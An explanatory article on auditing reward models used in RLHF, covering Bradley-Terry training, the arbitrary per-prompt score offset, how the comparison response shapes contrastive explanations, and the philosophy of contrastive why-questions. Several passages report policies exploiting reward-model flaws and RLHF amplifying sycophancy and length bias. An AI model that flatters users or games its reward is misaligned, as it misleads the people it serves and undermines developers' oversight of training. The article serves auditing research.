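# Contrastive Explanation of Reward Model Judgments: How the Comparison Response Shapes What an Audit Finds

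## Reward models and the question of why a response scored well

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, aiming to have it give higher rewards to the responses people prefer. They then use those rewards to train another model, usually the language model behind a chatbot, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model being trained, called the policy, generates far more responses than human raters could read, so the reward model scores them instead.

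Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the result, such as whether a calculation is correct or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, partly because a policy can exploit flaws in a learned reward. Open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. No program can reliably tell a considerate answer from a brusque one, so developers still rely on learned rewards for qualities like that.

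### How preference pairs train a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, and uses the last hidden state to predict the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes removing the layer that makes the prediction and training the rest of the model to output a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard version, which adds a small "head" to the language model. The head takes the hidden state at the last token of the response, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get the reward.

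The training data are comparisons between responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. Ranking four responses gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The contractors' rankings covered some 33,000 prompts, and each resulting training example contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

To learn from pairs, a reward model needs some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two strengths. If the strength is written as the exponential of a reward, p = exp(r), the formula becomes

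P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The margin is the difference r₁ − r₂ between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. It equals the logarithm of the predicted odds that a person prefers the first response. At a margin of 0 the model predicts an even split. At a margin of 1 it predicts that people will choose the first response about 73% of the time, and at a margin of 3 about 95%.

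Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, which for a single pair is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.05 and the pair hardly affects training. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes its score up relative to the other. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

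The resulting reward model is imprecise, though perhaps no more so than the human judgments it is trained on. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the team split the contractors into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of the group left out with just under 70%.

### What a policy learns from the reward

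The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a developer samples several responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the best. In rejection sampling, the developer also fine-tunes the language model on the responses that scored well. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty when the policy drifted from its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score leads the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

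This kind of training can change a model a great deal. Contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model had learned from human demonstrations and then from the reward. RLHF has since become one of several training stages. Lambert gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose published training recipe ends with a round that combines checkable rewards on reasoning problems with rewards from preference models.

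A policy learns whatever earns reward, whether or not anybody wanted it. Nadaf (2026), whose paper *reward-lens* presents software for studying the internals of reward models, calls the reward model the most safety-critical part of the process because the policy inherits its wrong preferences, often in amplified form. Length is the best-documented example. Longer responses are somewhat over-represented among the chosen ones in preference data, and according to earlier work reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), RLHF greatly amplifies this skew. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar process for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. It gives conditions linking the preference data to a bias in the reward, and that bias to a change in the policy's behaviour.

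Better data has not solved the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art, and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. For the length test, they took school mathematics questions and produced three answers to each: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. Padding should not affect that count, but in an older model it raised the count sharply. In several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, padding lowered the count, and a concise wrong answer sometimes scored higher than a long correct one. All five models also tended to score a wrong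 answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure".

The purpose of an audit is to produce findings like these by examining what a reward model rewards. A developer who learns that a reward model favors flattery before using it in training can still try to correct the problem.

### Explaining a score, or explaining a gap

An audit often begins with the question of why a particular response scored well. The training data doesn't contain the answer. Zhao describes a rater who compared two answers to a medical question and chose the one that was cautious and open about uncertainty over a shorter one that left out an important caveat. The label records only which answer won, so an auditor can't tell from it how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, or how the same rater would have judged two longer answers.

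So the auditor has to examine the trained model, usually by comparing the first response with a second. The response whose score or preference needs explaining is the target, and the response the auditor compares it with is the foil. Many explanations are attributions, which divide a model's output, or the difference between two outputs, among features of the text, individual words or parts of the network. For example, an attribution might assign two points to politeness and one to length.

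Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, chose to explain why one response beat another because standard explanation techniques need an output that means something by itself, and it is unclear what a reward means outside a comparison. More recent methods also start from pairs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain rewards. This model always receives a prompt with two responses, one of which scored higher, and lists behaviours that are more pronounced in the higher-scoring response.

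Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, studied a type of reward model that contains several small scorers, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight from the prompt. To find out what an expert does, they multiplied its weight by the difference between its scores for the chosen and the rejected response. Summed over all the experts, these products equal the margin. For each expert, they picked the ten pairs with the products largest in absolute value and had a language model describe what those pairs had in common. On data from Reddit, experts agreed with the full model on about 93% of the pairs that ranked highest by this product, compared with 78% of those that ranked highest by the router's weight alone. The weight depends only on the prompt, so it cannot show how an expert tells two responses apart.

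All three methods explain a margin. If that is typical, then an explanation of a reward usually explains the gap between a target and a foil, and the choice of foil helps determine what the auditor finds. This thesis, which is still to be tested, includes the word "usually" because Nadaf shows that the reward of a single response splits exactly into contributions from the layers of the network, without a second response. For preference pairs, Nadaf's software reports the differences between those contributions. Such a split may not answer the auditor's question, since a list of layers does not yet show whether the response scored well for being right or for being flattering.

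### A toy reward model

Real reward models are too complicated for anyone to write down what they reward. It helps to have a toy model whose rule is fully known. This one looks at three yes/no features of a response: whether it is correct (C), whether it is long (L) and whether it is flattering (F). Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The coding is crude, but real audits use similar ones: *BiasReducer* (2026) has a language model mark each response true or false for sycophancy, unsupported confidence and unnecessary verbosity. The toy model's reward is

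r = 4C + 2F + 2L − 3CL.

The last term applies only when a response is both correct and long. Because of it, length adds two points to a wrong answer but takes one away from a correct answer, and correctness is worth four points in a short answer but one in a long answer. (Fein and colleagues found the two directions of length bias in different reward models; this toy model combines them.) Flattery always adds two points. There are eight possible responses.

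| Response | (C, L, F) | Reward | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short, plain | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | |
| Wrong, short, flattering | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | Foil A |
| Wrong, long, plain | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | |
| Wrong, long, flattering | (0, 1, 1) | 4 | Foil C |
| Correct, short, plain | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | Foil B |
| Correct, short, flattering | (1, 0, 1) | 6 | |
| Correct, long, plain | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | |
| Correct, long, flattering | (1, 1, 1) | 5 | Target |

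Let the target be the correct, long and flattering response, which scores 5. Why did it win?

Suppose first that it won against foil A, which is wrong, short and flattering and scores 2. The target is correct and foil A is not; the target is long and foil A is short. Those are the only differences an auditor can cite. Both responses flatter the user, so flattery cannot account for any of the three-point margin, even though the model pays two points for it every time. An auditor who saw only this pair might report that the model likes correct, thorough answers, and would have no hint of the flattery problem. (How much of the margin to credit to correctness and how much to length is a further question. Because the two interact, it takes a rule such as the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the features could be added.)

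The second comparison is with foil B, the short, plain, correct answer, which scores 4. Correctness has the largest coefficient in the formula, but it can't explain the difference in score because both responses are correct. They differ only in length and flattery. Length lowers the score of a correct answer, so only flattery can have helped the target. Against this foil, the same response with the same score of 5 looks like evidence that the model rewards sycophancy.

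Foil C is wrong, long and flattering, and it also scores 4. It matches the target in everything except correctness, so the auditor can say only that the target won because it was correct.

The target scores one point higher than both foil B and foil C, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it the same 73% chance of being preferred in each comparison. However, the differences that could explain its higher score over B do not overlap with those that could explain its higher score over C. Neither explanation is mistaken, but a developer who read the first would probably want to retrain the reward model before using it to train a policy, while a developer who read the second would see no reason to.

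## What preference training fixes and what it leaves open

Preference training does not determine the target's score of 5, even though the score was the same in all three comparisons. A second reward model could score every response to the same prompt 100 points higher, giving the target 105, and still predict the same choices. This is a problem for an auditor who hopes to avoid choosing a foil by explaining the 5 itself.

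### One free number per prompt

Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone, so that it may equal 100 for one prompt and −3 for the next, and define a second reward model by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to one prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley-Terry probability and the training loss depend only on this difference, so both are the same for the two models. Zhao proves this and concludes that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because c(x) cancels in each one.

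Often the offset does no harm. Best-of-N sampling compares responses to one prompt, so it picks the same winner under r and r′. Reinforcement learning has the same optimum as well, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed. Suppose a penalty of strength β holds the policy near its starting point π₀. The best possible policy then gives response y the probability

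π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), and the probability stays where it was.

Developers therefore set the offset by convention, if at all. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that answers written by their contractors scored zero on average. They used one constant for all prompts, which left the differences between prompts unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a similar adjustment, subtracting a running mean of the rewards.

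Combining several reward models takes more care because each may have its own offset on a prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to score each response with five models and take, for example, the median. If the offsets differ, the median is not very informative, and the minimum may simply be the score from whichever model has the lowest offset on that prompt. They added a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair. The preference loss doesn't depend on the offset, so the penalty determines it, and the rewards for the training responses to a prompt average about zero. A positive score then means roughly "better than the responses that raters saw for this prompt", which is an implicit comparison with a foil distribution.

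### What the gradient of one score can show

A common way to explain a network's output is to compute its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes. This works for text because words enter a language model as lists of numbers. Adding c(x) to the reward adds the gradient of c to the gradient of any single score. Because c can be any smooth function of the prompt, the gradient of one score with respect to the prompt's words can take any value while every preference stays the same. The gradient of the margin cannot change, because c cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

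The toy reward model can show this once its prompts have features of their own. Let S be 1 if the user claims to be certain of something and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 if the prompt includes a thank-you. Suppose model M pays an extra point for flattery when the user sounds certain:

r = 4C + (2 + S)F + 2L − 3CL.

Model N is the same except for an offset, c = −4S + 6T. For a prompt with both features, the two models score the target (correct, long, flattering) and foil B (correct, short, plain) as follows.

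| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the target | 6 | 8 |
| Score of foil B | 4 | 6 |
| Margin | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted chance that a person prefers the target | 88% | 88% |
| Gradient of the target's score: certainty, thanks | 1, 0 | −3, 6 |
| Gradient of the margin: certainty, thanks | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

An auditor who looked only at the target's score in model N would report that politeness in the prompt matters most and that a user's certainty counts against the response. But politeness has no effect on which response the model prefers, and certainty helps the target beat foil B. Auditing the margin leads to the same findings in both models, but those findings still depend on the foil. Foil A is also flattering, so the extra point cancels and the gradient for certainty is 0.

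The offset depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of any gradient with respect to the response. Such a gradient already compares the response with a very slightly altered response to the same prompt.

Researchers encountered this problem earlier in image classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. (With two classes, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.) Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this amount can be any function of the image, so the gradient of a single logit can have any structure without changing the classifier's predictions.

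In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding ten times the network's activity for the top left corner of the image to every logit. They then used Grad-CAM, a gradient method that draws a heatmap over the image, to find a soccer ball. The heatmap built from logits moved to the top left corner, while the one built from probabilities stayed on the ball. Further training would not remove the added term, because the gradient of the loss with respect to it is exactly zero.

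A reward model's offset can be any function of the prompt, just as a classifier's offset can be any function of its input. The reward model has less freedom than the classifier because its offset cannot depend on the response.

### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) provides a general test for problems of this kind. The test groups together all reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity does not affect a use of the reward if every function in a group leads to the same result. Choosing the better of two responses to a prompt passes the test, and so does computing the gradient of a margin. Computing the gradient of a single score with respect to the prompt fails, as does comparing the rewards of responses to different prompts.

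Their theorems concern trajectories, meaning sequences of actions in an environment, and assume unlimited data. If raters compare complete trajectories, including ones with different starting points, the comparisons determine the total reward of each trajectory up to a single constant shared by all of them. If raters also compare fragments of any length, including an empty one whose reward is zero by definition, the comparisons determine that constant too. In preference data for chatbots, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so one constant per prompt remains undetermined.

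The theorems also show that the size of a margin depends on the assumption that raters' errors follow the logistic curve. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a margin from how often raters choose the worse response, so if raters never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only a ranking. An auditor therefore has better grounds for believing that a margin is positive than that it is 3.

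### The reference that attribution methods need

Many attribution methods, including Shapley values, divide up the difference between a model's output on the actual input and its output on a reference input. They do this regardless of how the model learned its scale, so this fact is separate from the previous one, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a model that predicts house prices in pounds has a meaningful zero, but an attribution of a £300,000 prediction still divides up the gap between that price and the predicted price of a reference house.

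The reference can change the result even when the models behave identically. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that recognise handwritten digits and give the same outputs. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the input. When the reference was all zeros, it gave different attributions for the two networks, because zero means black in the first and white in the second. The attributions matched when the reference was a black image for both. Plain gradients, which use no reference, were the same for both networks.

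Even with a fixed reward scale, an auditor would still have to choose a reference. A plain gradient needs no reference, but for prompt words it still includes the arbitrary offset c(x). When the reference is another response to the same prompt, the method splits up the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref). This difference is a margin, so c(x) cancels, and the reference is a foil. Shapley values with a single reference response work this way. If the auditor instead blanks out words of the prompt and keeps the response, the difference includes the change in c(x), and the preference data contain no information about that change.

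### A trained network still computes one score

One objection is that a finished reward model has particular weights and outputs a particular number. Model N adds six points when the user says thank you, so deleting the thank-you would lower the score by six. An attribution that reports this is correct.

The explanation is correct about the network, but it gives no reason to think that raters value thanks or that a policy trained on the score would learn anything from the thanks. An auditor debugging the network may care a good deal about where its offset comes from, but one trying to predict the policy's behaviour can usually ignore it.

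The margin depends on the random seeds used in training as well as on the data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On two sets of human preferences, models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 sampled responses more than half the time. An offset can't cause these disagreements, because all 16 responses answer the same prompt. Because real data are finite, the margin depends partly on the particular network when the responses are unlike those in the data. More comparisons could still correct a wrong margin, but no number of within-prompt comparisons could correct an offset.

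The offset need not be random, however. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the gradients of real classifiers look orderly even though training allows them to be anything. They hypothesized that a classifier's logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. The gradients became more structured when they trained networks to bring the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images, and less structured when they trained networks to push the two apart. An orderly explanation of a single score may therefore reflect something the network has learned, but not necessarily why it prefers one answer to another.

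### Filtering data across prompts

Developers do compare scores across prompts, commonly to filter training data. They score a large pool of responses to many prompts and keep the best. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how well reward models do this. Their main pool had four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. Six reward models, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings, scored all 1,512 responses. For each model, the researchers kept the 454 highest-scoring responses (30%) and looked up their human ratings.

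The pair-trained models did better than we would expect if the offsets were noise. The sets chosen by the six models had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice and 3.73 for the best possible one.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed each prompt's general score level. They had two small language models write twelve reference responses to every prompt, and subtracted the average score of those twelve from each candidate's score. This cannot change the ranking of responses to the same prompt, but it made the selection worse for all six reward models, by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the pair-trained ones and 0.07 to 0.15 for the rating-trained ones. On prompts with instructions that a program could check, the share of selected responses that complied also fell, by 6 to 11 percentage points.

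This is good evidence that a pair-trained model's scores carry some meaning across prompts. The loss function doesn't determine the offset, but the network has to compute it with the same weights that it uses to tell good responses from bad ones. Some information about quality therefore probably carries over, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Subtracting the average score of the twelve reference responses turns a raw score, which ranks responses on the model's own scale, into a margin against a foil distribution, which measures how far a candidate beats what those two small models would write. The margin's value for selection varied with the foils, and using only the six references from one of the models made selection worse by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points.

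The offsets also contain much that human ratings do not. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the between-prompt share, the fraction of score variation that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt.

| | Human ratings | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 (18 models) |
| HelpSteer2, a later dataset | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 (the six main models) |

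The estimate can fall slightly below zero when the prompts don't really differ. Some of the excess comes from the responses themselves. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, scores still clustered by original prompt, so responses to the same prompt must share features that the models reward or penalise. Prompt length also seems to matter. On HelpSteer2, all 17 reward models in that test gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half of the single-turn prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of the two halves barely differed. A developer who filtered by score would tend to discard responses to long prompts without good reason.

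### Ratings give the score a scale

Training on ratings constrains the offset. Suppose raters gave two responses 3 and 1, and a model scores them 4 and 2. The gap is correct, so a loss that depends only on the gap does not penalize the model for scoring both responses one point too high. A loss that squares the difference between each score and its rating adds one point for each response, and it reaches zero only if both scores fall by one point. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly observed that when models are trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a text is toxic, their scores need no adjustment before a developer combines them.

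To isolate the effect, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error for a group of responses to the same prompt into two parts, one for the differences among the responses and one for the gap between their average score and average rating. They then trained three versions of a small reward model on the same HelpSteer data, one with the correct averages, one with the averages shuffled among prompts, and one with the averages part of the loss left out. With 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by the version without averages, but it ranked slightly fewer pairs of responses to the same prompt correctly (75.3% compared with 76.1%).

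"Why did this response score 3.2?" is a reasonable question about a rating-trained model, since 3.2 is a prediction of the rating a rater would give. But the scale is only as good as the raters' use of it, and a rater who gives a 3 presumably has some standard in mind, perhaps the answers they are used to seeing. An auditor who answers with an additive attribution also still has to divide the 3.2 relative to some reference.

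### An option to reject everything

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose another way to fix the zero. Raters see several responses and may choose one or reject them all. Economists call such an alternative an outside option. The model sets the reward of rejecting everything to 0, and the probability of choosing response i is

P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + …),

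where the 1 in the denominator is exp(0), for the outside option. Adding a constant to every response now changes the probabilities, because the outside option doesn't move with them.

In the toy example, the target and foil B score 5 and 4 on the original prompt. If raters' standard for that prompt is 3, the new rewards are 2 and 1, and raters choose the target 67% of the time, foil B 24% and neither 9%. If the standard is 6, the rewards are −1 and −2, and raters reject both responses 67% of the time. In both cases, 73% of the raters who choose a response choose the target, and ordinary preference data would record only that figure.

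This builds in a foil rather than removing it. Rearranging the formula shows that Rᵢ is the log odds of choosing response i over rejecting everything, so it is a margin with the same foil every time. An auditor therefore no longer has to pick a foil and can compare one audit with another. But the standard raters use when deciding whether to reject everything varies. Rho and Lee expect raters to demand more of a factual answer than of a creative one, and their model learns the reward relative to that standard without estimating the standard separately. If a word in the prompt raises R, the auditor cannot tell from R alone whether the response suits that prompt better or whether raters lowered their standard.

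Their experiment was small and used simulated raters. A sentiment classifier supplied the true quality of film-review continuations, and the outside option had a true value of 0 for every prompt, so the experiment did not test a standard that varies across prompts. On 1,000 prompts, picking the highest-scoring of N samples let through more unacceptable texts as N grew, from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. A method based only on which response is better could not have rejected any of these texts. Sampling in two batches of 16, with a stricter acceptance threshold, cut the number to 63 and lowered average quality only slightly.

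### Questions that survive without a foil

An auditor can ask some questions about a single score without supplying a second response. For example, the auditor can ask how the network computed the score, including which layers contributed and how changing a word of the prompt would affect it. The answers describe that particular network and might differ for another network with identical preferences.

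Another question is whether a response will pass a filter. The offset belongs in this explanation because it affects the outcome. If a developer used model N to filter data, polite prompts would be over-represented in what remained, and the gradient of a single score would correctly show this. A filter that keeps a fixed share of the pool still compares each response with the lowest-scoring response it keeps, which usually answers a different prompt. An auditor can also ask what rating to expect if the model was trained on ratings, or whether raters would accept the response at all if the training included an outside option.

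An auditor cannot tell from a single score which features of the prompt led a pair-trained model to favor a response. That requires a margin, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Methods that normalise rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt also discard the offset those responses share, so explanations for a policy trained that way should also concern differences between responses. Explaining a margin still relies on each response having one score regardless of what it is compared with, which may not be true of people's preferences.

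## Why this rather than that: the philosophy of contrastive questions

Philosophers of science faced the auditor's problem long before reward models existed. Two people can ask why the same event happened and need different answers. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India, which a peasant there may explain by the drought and a World Health Organization official may explain by the government's failure to store enough food. Lipton suggests that they are asking different questions. The peasant is comparing this year with other years, when India also had no reserves but the rains came. The official is comparing India with other countries, which also had a drought but had stored food.

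Most of this literature is about fires, illnesses and elections, but it deals with the auditor's question of which facts about a target and a foil can explain why the target scored higher.

### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980) pointed out in *The Scientific Image* that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean several things. The speaker may want to know why it was Adam who ate it, why he ate the apple and no other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't hand it back, but not why he passed over the other fruit.

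Van Fraassen concluded that a why-question has three parts. The topic is the statement that needs explaining, here that Adam ate the apple. The contrast class is the set of alternatives being considered, including the topic itself. The relevance relation specifies what kind of reason the questioner wants. The question presupposes that the topic is true, that every other member of the contrast class is false, and that at least one reason of the right kind exists.

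Khalifa, who also holds that all explanations are contrastive, observes that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry differs from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology. An auditor can likewise compare a response with another response to the same prompt or with a response to a different prompt. Preference data support only the first comparison, because the rewards for each prompt have their own arbitrary offset.

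The relevance relation matters just as much. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know what events led up to it, such as somebody closing a switch by mistake. Or they may already know those events and want the standing conditions that allowed them to have this effect, such as a strong magnetic field. "Why did the target beat foil B?" is ambiguous in the same way. The answer could be about the text (the target flatters the user), the network (certain layers contributed more to the target's score), or the training data (raters tended to choose flattering answers). All three can be true at once, but an auditor who wants one will not be satisfied with another.

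Some questions of this form have no answer. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and only some of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers do not, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If she asks why he has it and the other members of his country club do not, and they all had untreated syphilis too, that answer no longer works, and there may be no other. Likewise, an auditor may have no answer when the foil shares every feature on the auditor's list with the response being explained.

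In van Fraassen's view, a good answer favors the topic over its alternatives by changing their relative probabilities, even if it doesn't make the topic itself more probable. In his example, ten of a thousand possible outcomes start with a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 start close to zero. Given the answer, the first outcome has a probability of 0.090 and every other outcome about 0.001, so the first stands out even though it has become slightly less likely. To calculate these probabilities, we have to set aside our knowledge of what happened, since otherwise the topic would already have a probability of 1. Van Fraassen gives no general rule for what else to set aside.

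The toy reward model allows a simple version of this calculation. Without its flattery, the target would score 3 against foil B's 4, and the Bradley-Terry formula would give it a 27% chance of being preferred. With the flattery, it scores 5 and its chance rises to 73%, so the flattery favors the target. Foil A also flatters the user, and removing the flattery from both responses leaves the margin at 3 and the target's chance at 95%, so flattery gives the target no advantage over foil A.

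One true answer can also make another irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, only because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Once we know which department Janet applied to, her sex does not help explain why she was rejected. Length may be irrelevant in the same way in Zhao's example of the two medical answers, where the shorter one left out an important caveat. If the caveat accounts for the rater's choice, it is still true that the winning answer was longer, but its length does not help explain the choice.

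### What can count as relevant

Salmon and Kitcher (1997) raise the main objection to this analysis in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, first published in 1987. They argue that without some limit on the relevance relation, almost anything can explain almost anything. For example, if the relevance relation is the influence of the stars, then a correct description of where the planets stood on 22 November 1963 counts as an answer to why John F. Kennedy died on that day rather than on another day of that year. They argue that van Fraassen must either accept such explanations or admit that good theories have some objective virtue besides fitting the observable facts, which he had denied.

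The same trick works on rewards. Suppose the relevance relation is the number of times a response uses the letter "e". Two responses longer than a few words will almost always have different counts, so an auditor can cite that difference to explain nearly every preference.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, defend van Fraassen with an argument they credit to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen allows a factor to explain something only if it is relevant according to accepted science, and context then selects among the relevant factors. Astrological factors are not relevant by that standard, so he too would reject the question about Kennedy. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks the objection rests on a misreading of the role of context. Lloyd and Anderson add that a more demanding standard of objectivity would make no difference in practice,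 because we can judge which relations are objective only by our best current theories.

They illustrate this with a group of people of whom only one developed lung cancer. Jane, who accepts a medical theory on which smoking matters, answers that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes, without scientific grounds, that smoking is irrelevant. He isn't entitled to reject the question and can say at most that he doesn't know the answer.

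This reply works for astrology, but it helps an auditor less. No accepted theory lists the features that a particular reward model responds to, since finding them is the purpose of the audit. For many features the auditor starts out knowing as little as Dick does, and so has to experiment. If changing the number of "e"s alone doesn't change the score, the letter count explains nothing, even if it clearly differs between the two responses. Such experiments show which features can affect the score, and the foil then determines which of those features are relevant to the question.

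### Three accounts of "rather than"

Lipton compares three accounts of how this second step works. The simplest, which he calls the exclusion model and associates with Dennis Temple, is that we explain why P happened and add that P ruled out Q. This fails for contrasts in which P does not rule out Q. Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from developing it too, yet we can explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis if only Smith had syphilis. The exclusion model also makes the foil irrelevant whenever P does rule out Q. If Johnson won a race, whatever explains why he beat Christie would have to explain equally well why he beat Williams. In the toy model, the whole explanation would be "the target scored 5, and only one response can win," whether the foil was B or C.

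David Lewis proposed that we explain P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, in 1979 he went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this, because it would not have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. His wish to see friends does not explain it, because he had friends in both places.

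Lipton then supposes that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lewis could try applying the test to kinds of cause, such as "an invitation", instead of to particular causes, but that would rule out too much. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the test would reject the Monash invitation even when Oxford had not invited him.

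On Lipton's own account, we explain P rather than Q by citing an actual difference between the two cases, namely a cause of P that has no counterpart in the other case. He models this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar one where it does not. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, quotes Lipton's 1990 wording of the second half of the condition as "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". The Monash invitation explains Lewis's choice only if Oxford did not invite him. Smith's syphilis explains his paresis only in contrast with someone who didn't have syphilis. The drought explains why India had a famine this year and not in other years, but not why India had one while other countries with a drought did not.

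For a reward audit, this means that politeness cannot explain why a model preferred response A to response B if B is equally polite. Lewis's test wrongly counts A's politeness as an explanation, because it raised A's score and would not have been a cause of B's winning. B's own politeness would have helped B win instead. The test makes the same mistake with the Monash invitation when Oxford has sent one too.

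A shared feature can still affect the outcome. In the toy model, a short, plain answer beats a long, plain one if both are correct and loses to it if both are wrong. When both are correct, they differ only in length, but their shared correctness determines whether being shorter helps or hurts. Lipton's condition treats correctness as part of the background, which is right for this pair. An auditor who omitted this background and reported that the model scores shorter answers higher would be mistaken about every pair of wrong answers.

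### Problems the difference condition leaves open

Lipton admits that his account is too simple. It needs a rule for what counts as a corresponding cause. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence obviously does not make the Monash invitation explanatory. The account also needs a rule for how broadly to describe a cause. Suppose A opens with "Thank you for asking" and B ends with "I hope this helps". If the cause is described as politeness, the two phrases correspond and neither explains the preference. If it is described as opening with thanks, only A has it. Attributing a preference to individual words describes causes more narrowly than attributing it to concepts, so the two methods can explain the same pair differently without either being wrong.

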